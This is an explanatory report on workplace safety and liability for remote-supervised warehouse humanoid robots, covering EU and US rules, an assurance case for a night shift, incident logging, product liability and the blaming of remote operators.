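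They may not arrive on time, though. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the amendments, Parliament or the Council can object within two months and extend this period by another two. The Commission therefore has to adopt the acts by early April 2028 to allow for the full period, and much earlier if makers are to have time to prepare. The amendments contain no fallback if the Commission misses that date. In the meantime, makers can use AI Act standards to show that they meet the machinery requirements, but Ståhl and Romani rightly point out that a standard can't add a protection that the law lacks.

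The unions also fear a narrower definition of "safety component". The new text covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people, so AI emergency braking should still qualify. A maker might try to avoid the classification by describing pedestrian detection as driver assistance, since the recitals exclude AI meant solely to assist users. The detector should still qualify under the second half of the definition, because its failure endangers people however the maker describes it.

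The unions' stronger argument is that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, as industriAll Europe wrote in a letter to the Parliament's negotiator. The recitals of the new regulation confirm this. Makers could fold AI checks into their existing risk and quality systems. Lawmakers could have made those provisions easier to use and left machinery where it was in the Act.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* notes that machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in machines can also affect work pace, task allocation and monitoring. The Act still covers some of these effects because it treats software that rates workers as high-risk. But a robot that sets a packer's pace just by delivering totes faster doesn't rate anyone, and the main protection left in machinery law is the ergonomic rule about work rate.

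*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, concludes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, and that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. This is a fair assessment for makers' duties, but it doesn't help with Article 26, because the delegated acts can leave that article out and still comply.

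### The United States

OSHA, the federal safety regulator, confirms in *Robotics* that the United States has no workplace safety standard specific to robots. It instead applies its general rules, including machine-guarding rules that require protection from moving parts. Where no specific rule covers a hazard, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. According to Control Design's *Educating OSHA compliance officers on robot safety*, OSHA can issue a citation only if a standard or the general duty clause applies, the employer violated it, there was a hazard, and employees were exposed to that hazard.

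OSHA's lockout rule, which is especially relevant to on-site supervisors, requires workers to cut off a machine's energy, lock the switch and make any stored energy safe before servicing it. OSHA notes that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment, when somebody is temporarily within the robot's reach. A standing humanoid has stored energy, which is another reason to make it sit before anyone services it.

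The ANSI/A3 R15.08 standard for industrial mobile robots is more specific but voluntary. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the standard's three parts address the maker, the integrator and the user. The third part, which the Association for Advancing Automation (A3, 2026) published on 23 April, sets out how employers can keep risk acceptable in daily use through risk assessment and management of change. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) also lists employee training among that part's topics.

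Management of change means checking the effects of a change before relying on the old safety measures. Under Part 1, the maker documents the environment it designed the robot for, and under Part 3, the employer keeps track of the current environment. If a warehouse adds a ramp or starts storing goods that leak, its environment may no longer match the documented one, and somebody has to reassess the risk. Part 1 is also written mainly for places where the people who interact with the robots have been trained, which may not be true of an agency worker on a first night shift.

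A voluntary standard can still have legal consequences. A customer may require it by contract, and OSHA can use it as evidence that employers recognise a hazard and have a practical way to reduce it. OSHA may also base citations on its own robot guidance, according to the law firm Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*.

More specific federal rules for humanoids are not close. In November 2026, NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research, issued a notice asking the public eight questions about humanoids, including which hazards matter most. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the notice proposes no new rules.

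| Rule | Binding? | Who must act | What it means for supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | Maker | A view of the robot, alerts and limited orders |
| Delegated acts on AI in machinery | Yes, once adopted, by 2 August 2028 | Maker | AI designed for human oversight |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, from 2 December 2027, but not for AI safety components in machinery | Employer | Competent overseers for software that rates workers |
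| EU workplace safety directives | Yes, through national law | Employer | Training, information, breaks, some protection for acting in danger |
| OSHA's general duty clause and lockout rule | Yes | Employer | Protection from recognised hazards, safe fault clearing |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 Part 3 | No, unless a contract or regulator requires it | Employer | Training, risk assessment, management of change |

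None of the binding rules specifies how many robots one person may supervise or how quickly that person must respond. An employer has to work out both for its own site and be able to justify both figures.

### An assurance case for one night shift

One way to do this is with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Machinery Regulation doesn't require one. Gaps are easier to find in an assurance case than in a folder of certificates because each piece of evidence has to support a particular claim.

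Take an invented warehouse where 40 humanoids move totes from ten at night until six in the morning. Six remote supervisors share the fleet, and a shift lead is on site. The case leaves out collisions and falls, which are a matter for barriers and protective stops. The claim is:

*When a robot creates a slower hazard during this shift, a supervisor will notice it, understand it and act before the time limit for that hazard runs out.*

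The time limits come from the site's risk assessment. De Koning proposes deciding how much to rely on the supervisor by using five levels of controllability, which depend on how well the machine recognises a hazard and how well it can respond, given human reaction times. The method is still unproven, but those are the right things to check for each hazard. If the robot can't recognise the hazard itself, the employer has to find another way for the supervisor to learn of it.

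Suppose a robot leaves a trolley across an emergency exit, and the employer has decided that nothing may block the exit for more than five minutes. The requirement is then

time to notice + wait for a free supervisor + time to understand + time to act ≤ 300 seconds.

In the slowest drill so far, these took 60, 20, 40 and 120 seconds, or 240 seconds in total. Acting takes the longest because the supervisory function doesn't let the remote supervisor make the robot move the trolley. Instead, the supervisor stops the robot and calls the shift lead, who walks over and pushes the trolley aside.

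The employer needs seven kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it should contain | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Who has practised which faults, on which version of the console | A new supervisor may misread the screen |
| Staffing limits | The minimum number of supervisors for 40 robots, breaks included | Requests wait too long on a busy night |
| Alarm tests | Results of staging each hazard on the floor and checking that an alert arrives | Nobody knows whether the supervisor would notice |
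| Timed drills | Full response times for every supervisor, including at four in the morning | "In time" is a guess |
| Authority to stop | A written rule, plus records of real stops and what happened to the people who made them | Supervisors hesitate or ask permission first |
| Handover rules | A list of open requests, paused robots and muted alarms, which the next person confirms | The new shift doesn't know what it has inherited |
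| Triggers for review | Events that suspend the claim until somebody checks it again | The case describes a fleet that no longer exists |

Drills provide the most direct evidence that supervisors respond in time, but many are needed. By the same reasoning as for a clean record of robot hours, it takes 59 drills without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that supervisors respond in time at least 95 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Six supervisors doing one drill each per week would take about ten weeks. The combined result can also hide one slow supervisor, and even someone who has passed all ten of their drills may have a true success rate as low as 74 percent. Employers should look at the slowest responses as well as the average, since the average can be three minutes even when one response in ten takes seven.

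Supervisors' authority to stop robots is harder to document. A policy that anyone may stop a robot is weak evidence if supervisors' bonuses depend on totes per hour. Stronger evidence would be a record showing that someone halted 12 robots at three in the morning because of a false alarm and faced no consequences for the 20 minutes of lost work. If a site has frequent alarms but no supervisor has stopped a robot in months, the employer should find out why.

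Shift handovers can make good alarms ineffective. For example, if the evening shift mutes a camera's alarm while somebody cleans the lens, the night shift may assume the camera has detected no problems. Requiring the incoming supervisor to confirm every muted alarm takes a minute or two and removes this risk.

The triggers should include a new policy version, a change to the console or the building, a missed drill, and waiting times above the limit. The policy update in the earlier staffing example would more than double the number of supervisors the fleet needs. All the drill results on file that night would date from when supervisors had much less to do.

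Good drill results can partly make up for missing training records, because they show what the supervisors can do. Without alarm tests, however, the claim fails. Suppose the site has passed 59 drills, each starting with a test alert on the supervisor's screen. The drills show that people respond well to alerts. But the fleet manager records the trolley at the exit as a successful delivery, so a real case would trigger no alert, and there would be no limit on how long it could go unnoticed. More training, more staff and faster drills wouldn't change this. The employer would need a sensor at the exit, or a shift lead who walks past it often enough to meet the five-minute limit.

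Missing authority to stop a robot is almost as serious, because a supervisor who has to phone a manager first may use up the remaining minute waiting for an answer. Missing staffing limits are easier to overlook, since the claim may hold on most nights and fail when two people call in sick. In the staffing example, dropping from six supervisors to four adds nearly two minutes to the average wait, which would raise the slowest response here to nearly six minutes.

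At the limit of 70 percent busy time, four supervisors can handle about 30 robots. The shift lead should idle the other ten until morning, which avoids the need to find two more people.

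## Who answers when someone is hurt

Suppose the shift lead in the invented warehouse leaves all 40 robots running with only four remote operators on duty. The warehouse is in Germany, and its robots arrived after the EU's new machinery and product liability rules began to apply. One robot, running a policy its maker released a week ago, is carrying a 15-kilogram tote past a packing table. The operator who will get its next request is still freeing another robot's arm.

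- 02:13:50: The robot's wrist sensors first register the tote slipping.
- 02:14:24: The robot asks for help but keeps walking.
- 02:14:30: The tote falls and breaks a packer's foot.
- 02:15:40: The operator opens the request.

There are several possible explanations. The new policy may make the robot grip too loosely. The employer switched to smoother totes three days earlier, and the maker had tested the policy only on the old ones. Perhaps the robot should have sent its request for help sooner, or put the tote down first. The shift was also two operators short. The maker, the employer and the contractor that supplies the operators will probably each favour a different explanation.

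### What an investigator needs

| Record | What it could show | Who usually holds it | How it could be lost or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy version and settings | Whether the new policy grips differently | Maker | A rollback the next morning replaces it on the robot |
| Camera, force and joint readings | When the tote began to slip | Employer, on the robot or a site server | The robot overwrites its last few minutes of video |
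| Operator's screen | Whether the operator could see the request | Contractor | The console logs the alert but not what it displayed |
| Operator's inputs | What the operator did, and when | Contractor or maker | The console's clock disagrees with the robot's |
| Network state | Whether the request arrived late | Employer and cloud operator | Wi-Fi equipment may keep logs for only a few days |
| Site changes | When the totes changed and who checked the effects | Employer or integrator | Nobody wrote it down, or somebody did so after the accident |

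A clock that runs fast or slow by 20 parts per million drifts 1.7 seconds a day, or about 12 seconds a week, if nothing corrects it. A request that arrived immediately could look as if the network had delayed it by 12 seconds, twice the time between the request and the fall. The robots, consoles and network equipment should set their clocks from one source and log when they last did so.

Engineers will want to rerun the policy on the recorded images to see whether it drops the tote again. Many policies start each movement from random noise, so the same images can lead to a different grip. The log therefore has to include the movement the policy produced, and preferably the random numbers it used.

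Investigators can easily overlook what the operator's screen showed. The alert may have appeared behind another window, or beside a frozen image that showed the tote still secure. A console can log which feeds and alerts it displayed, and where on the screen, in a few kilobytes and without filming the operator.

Investigators must also know which robot was involved, since identical machines swap stations, receive new arms and change owners. China's draft guideline on humanoid standards would set common rules for defining, coding and reading each machine's unique identifier, according to Xinhua. Public comment was due to close on 23 September. Such an identifier would link a robot to its repairs and earlier accidents. Investigators would need a separate identifier for the policy that controls the robot, because the same machine may have behaved differently eight days earlier.

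### What the law requires makers to log and report

The European Union's Machinery Regulation contains three logging requirements that matter here.

| What the machine must record | How long | Does it help the packer? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of changes to its installed software or configuration | No period given | Yes, it should show the policy update |
| Data on "interventions", and the versions of safety software uploaded | Five years after the upload | Probably not, because the gripping policy isn't safety software |
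| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | One year after collection | Perhaps, if a learned detector let the robot walk so close to the table |

The one-year rule covers only machines with self-evolving behaviour, a term whose meaning is still disputed. The five-year rule refers to an "intervention", but the Regulation uses that word elsewhere for somebody interfering with hardware or software, so the five-year log probably needn't contain any commands from a remote operator.

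The one-year and five-year records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies. The packer can't demand them under the Regulation. The record-keeping rules are design requirements, so they don't specify whether the maker or the employer stores the data.

The delegated acts due by August 2028 will apply the AI Act's rules on keeping logs and reporting serious incidents to machinery, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, makers of high-risk systems must keep logs for at least six months. They must report a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health, within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if somebody died. While investigating, they must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

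The maker can follow that restriction and still address the safety risk from the other 39 robots, which are carrying smooth totes under the same policy. It can save a copy of the policy and its settings, inform the authorities, and then roll back the fleet.

The future reporting duty may not cover the packer's accident, because it concerns AI that serves as a safety component. A failed person detector would count, but a policy that caused the robot to drop a tote probably wouldn't. The employer still has to record and report the accident under workplace safety law, but may report only that a tote fell. Other customers could keep using the policy without hearing about the broken foot. A supply contract can close this gap by requiring the employer to report an accident to the maker within a day, and the maker to warn its other customers.

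### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The packer may sue long after the recordings have been deleted. Under the short retention limits described earlier, most robot recordings would be gone within days or months, but the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives an injured person three years to start a case. The three years begin when the person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

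Setting the retention period by type of record makes more sense than storing all the video for three years. Storing it all would intrude on workers' privacy, and video from the 100-robot fleet in the earlier example would take up about 5,400 TB.

Policy versions can be kept for the full ten years. A full copy of the policy π0.5 takes up about 7.24 GB, so a new version every week comes to

520 × 7.24 GB = about 3.8 TB,

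which fits on one hard disk. If a factory or regulator has required the maker to stop using a version, the archived copy should be sealed and available only for legal claims.

Routine video can be deleted after a week. One or two days would be too short, because somebody with a sore foot may not see a doctor until after the weekend. During that week nobody should be able to open the footage without an incident number.

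An incident should automatically stop the deletion of robot data. The robot may have logged a successful delivery, so an entry in the first-aid book or a worker's complaint should also stop it. Saving ten minutes of video from nearby robots takes about 1.5 GB per robot. The employer and the robot's maker should each receive a copy with the same hash, so that neither can alter it unnoticed. The GDPR allows companies to keep personal data they need for legal claims, but they should delete their copies once the claim is over or the deadline for bringing one has passed.

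Operators' inputs are small but personal. The log can identify operators by a code, with the key to the names kept separately.

### Who pays in the EU

The packer would first turn to Germany's statutory accident insurance, which pays for treatment and lost earnings regardless of fault. In return, workers generally can't sue their own employer for an injury unless the employer caused it intentionally. The insurance doesn't compensate pain and suffering, so the packer has a reason to pursue the other companies. The insurer may also pursue them to recover its costs.

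| Party | Why it might have to pay | What it could argue |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | It ran the shift short of operators and changed the totes | Accident insurance replaces the packer's claim |
| Integrator | It planned the route past the packing table | The route was safe for the original totes |
| Robot maker | The robot or its policy was defective | The employer's new totes caused the slip |
| Model supplier | Its base model was a defective component | The maker's own retraining caused the fault |
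| Remote-operation contractor | Its operator answered too late | Nobody could have reacted in six seconds |

The Product Liability Directive applies mainly to the robot maker and the companies that supply its parts. An injured packer has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, so a robot's control policy can be defective even if every motor works.

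Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. A maker that can supply updates counts as having control. The maker of a robot with a week-old policy therefore can't defend itself by showing that the robot was safe at delivery. It could still argue that scientific knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the robot was under its control. Releasing a policy with a firmer grip the following week wouldn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

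The directive also helps with evidence. Once the packer has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect in any of these cases:

- The robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.
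- An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the injury.
- Technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, and the packer shows that a defect is likely.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a piece held by a machine must not fall, so the dropped tote may be enough for a presumption. The maker may try to rebut it by pointing out that the Regulation allows for current technology not always meeting every requirement in full, or by showing that the new totes were too slippery for any reasonable gripper. The second argument is weaker than it looks because warehouses often change their totes and the maker has to account for foreseeable use.

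Disclosure has two weaknesses. First, it applies only to evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a maker that deletes its records quickly has little to hand over. The presumption for technical complexity partly makes up for this, but a maker shouldn't benefit from deleting records, which is another reason to require incident files by contract. Second, the employer and the contractor hold the records of the tote change and the operator's screen, so if the packer sues only the maker, access to those records depends on national law.

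A model supplier can be liable alongside the maker if its model made the robot defective. The supplier is not liable if the defect came from the robot's design or the maker's instructions. The integrator becomes a manufacturer under the directive if it substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control and then puts it into service. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer and the authorised representative are also liable, so a packer injured by a Chinese or American robot has someone in Europe to sue.

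The directive is less clear about the remote-operation contractor. It treats a digital service as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without that service. A cloud fleet manager fits this description, but it is doubtful that a person steering a robot's hand does, and the packer would probably have to prove negligence under national law.

If several companies are liable under the directive, the packer can claim the full amount from any one of them. The maker still owes the full amount if the operator answered late or the employer changed the totes, although the packer's own carelessness may reduce it. Foley advises companies to define accountability in their contracts. Such clauses set how the companies share the cost, but they can't limit what the maker owes the packer under the directive.

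The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May moved by one day. A robot delivered in November stays under the old rules, although an injured worker could argue that a later policy is a new product. Covington (2025) expects more claims, partly because the directive covers AI and psychological harm. Member states first have to turn it into national law, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found in June that many had made little progress. Germany's parliament gave its bill a first reading in March, and the law is due to take effect on 9 December, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

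### The United States

American workers' compensation is a similar bargain. It pays medical costs and part of lost wages regardless of fault, and in exchange the worker usually can't sue the employer. The worker can still sue the robot maker, the integrator or another outside company. In a product suit, the worker generally has to prove the defect without the EU's presumptions, but can demand documents from the defendants and subpoena the employer's records. American juries can also award far more money.

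A current case illustrates both routes. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, was helping dismantle a FANUC industrial arm at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, on 22 July 2023. According to his complaint, the arm swung free, threw him to the floor and knocked him unconscious. Manufacturing Dive reports that he is seeking $51 million from Tesla and FANUC, including about $1 million for medical costs so far. Tesla has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that workers' compensation is his only remedy against his employer.

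Hinterdobler also alleges that Tesla has video of the accident and hasn't let him see it despite several requests. These claims are unproven. He sued exactly two years after the accident. By then, a site with a six-month limit would have deleted any video that nobody had set aside.

The arm was a conventional industrial robot, as were most of the machines in the available accident records. Manufacturing Dive cites a 2024 analysis of OSHA data that found 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022, with 93 injuries, including finger amputations and fractures. The Independent also describes how a FANUC robot trapped and killed a maintenance engineer at a Michigan car parts factory in 2015. These records show that robots can kill and maim, but they are of little use for judging how risky humanoids are, because they don't include the hours people spent near robots and almost all of them predate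 commercial humanoids.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

In the best-known legal dispute over humanoid safety, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 over his dismissal. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

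Gruendel says he warned the executives, including chief executive Brett Adcock, that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, says the warning refers to tests of Figure 02, the model that worked at BMW's Spartanburg plant. Notebookcheck reports that Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. A spokesperson said the company would discredit the allegations in court. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that, as of 6 December 2026, none of the claims had been tested at trial.

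The robots' safety at BMW depends on whether people came close to them without adequate protection. The allegation about force, even if true, doesn't settle that, because an ordinary industrial arm can also fracture a skull, which is why it works behind a fence. The trial may not settle it either. Californian law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, so Gruendel could win without proving that the robots were dangerous. He could also lose even if they were dangerous, because Figure might show that it would have dismissed him anyway.

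A written warning like the one he describes would matter more in an injury case. If a manufacturer's safety chief had identified a hazard before it hurt someone, an American jury could consider punitive damages.

### Is the operator to blame?

The records describe the remote operator's conduct in more detail than anyone else's. The console logs every click to a fraction of a second, while a manager's decision to run the night shift with four people may never be written down. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails.

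In the packer's case, blaming the operator would be wrong. On the earlier figures, an operator needs about eight seconds to open the video and understand it, and the robot gave only six seconds' warning. Two more operators wouldn't have helped, even if the roster looks bad in court. If the robot had alerted an operator when its wrist sensors first registered the slip, the warning would have been 40 seconds, and a free operator could probably have stopped the robot before it reached the packer. But if the operator had the average two-minute queue, the alert would not have been answered in time, and the employer's staffing would have been one of the causes.

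An investigation should establish whether the operator could see the alert, had enough time to respond, and had a command that would have prevented the injury. The operator's carelessness matters only if all three were true. Some operators will deserve blame, such as one who closes a request without opening the video.

European law gives operators some protection. The Machinery Regulation requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation not lead to hazardous situations, so a maker that blames an accident on a predictable operator error may be admitting that its design was faulty. But these rules mainly determine who compensates the packer, and they don't stop an employer from dismissing the operator or a prosecutor from bringing charges. German accident insurance normally shields colleagues at the same company from the packer's claims, but an operator who works for a separate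 contractor may not have that protection.

The clearest precedent is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react, so the case doesn't show that the law punishes people for accidents they couldn't prevent. But the investigators also criticised Uber for inadequate oversight of its safety drivers, which suggests that the concern about uneven blame is justified even when the person operating the machine made a mistake.

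Investigators can check their own judgement by showing a replay of the operator's screen to ten colleagues who don't know the outcome. If seven of them make the same choice, one person's carelessness is unlikely to be the cause. The incident file should also contain the roster, the length of the queue and the number of false alarms that shift. An operator who dismisses a real alarm after four false ones in a row has made a mistake, but whoever set the alarm's threshold could have predicted it.
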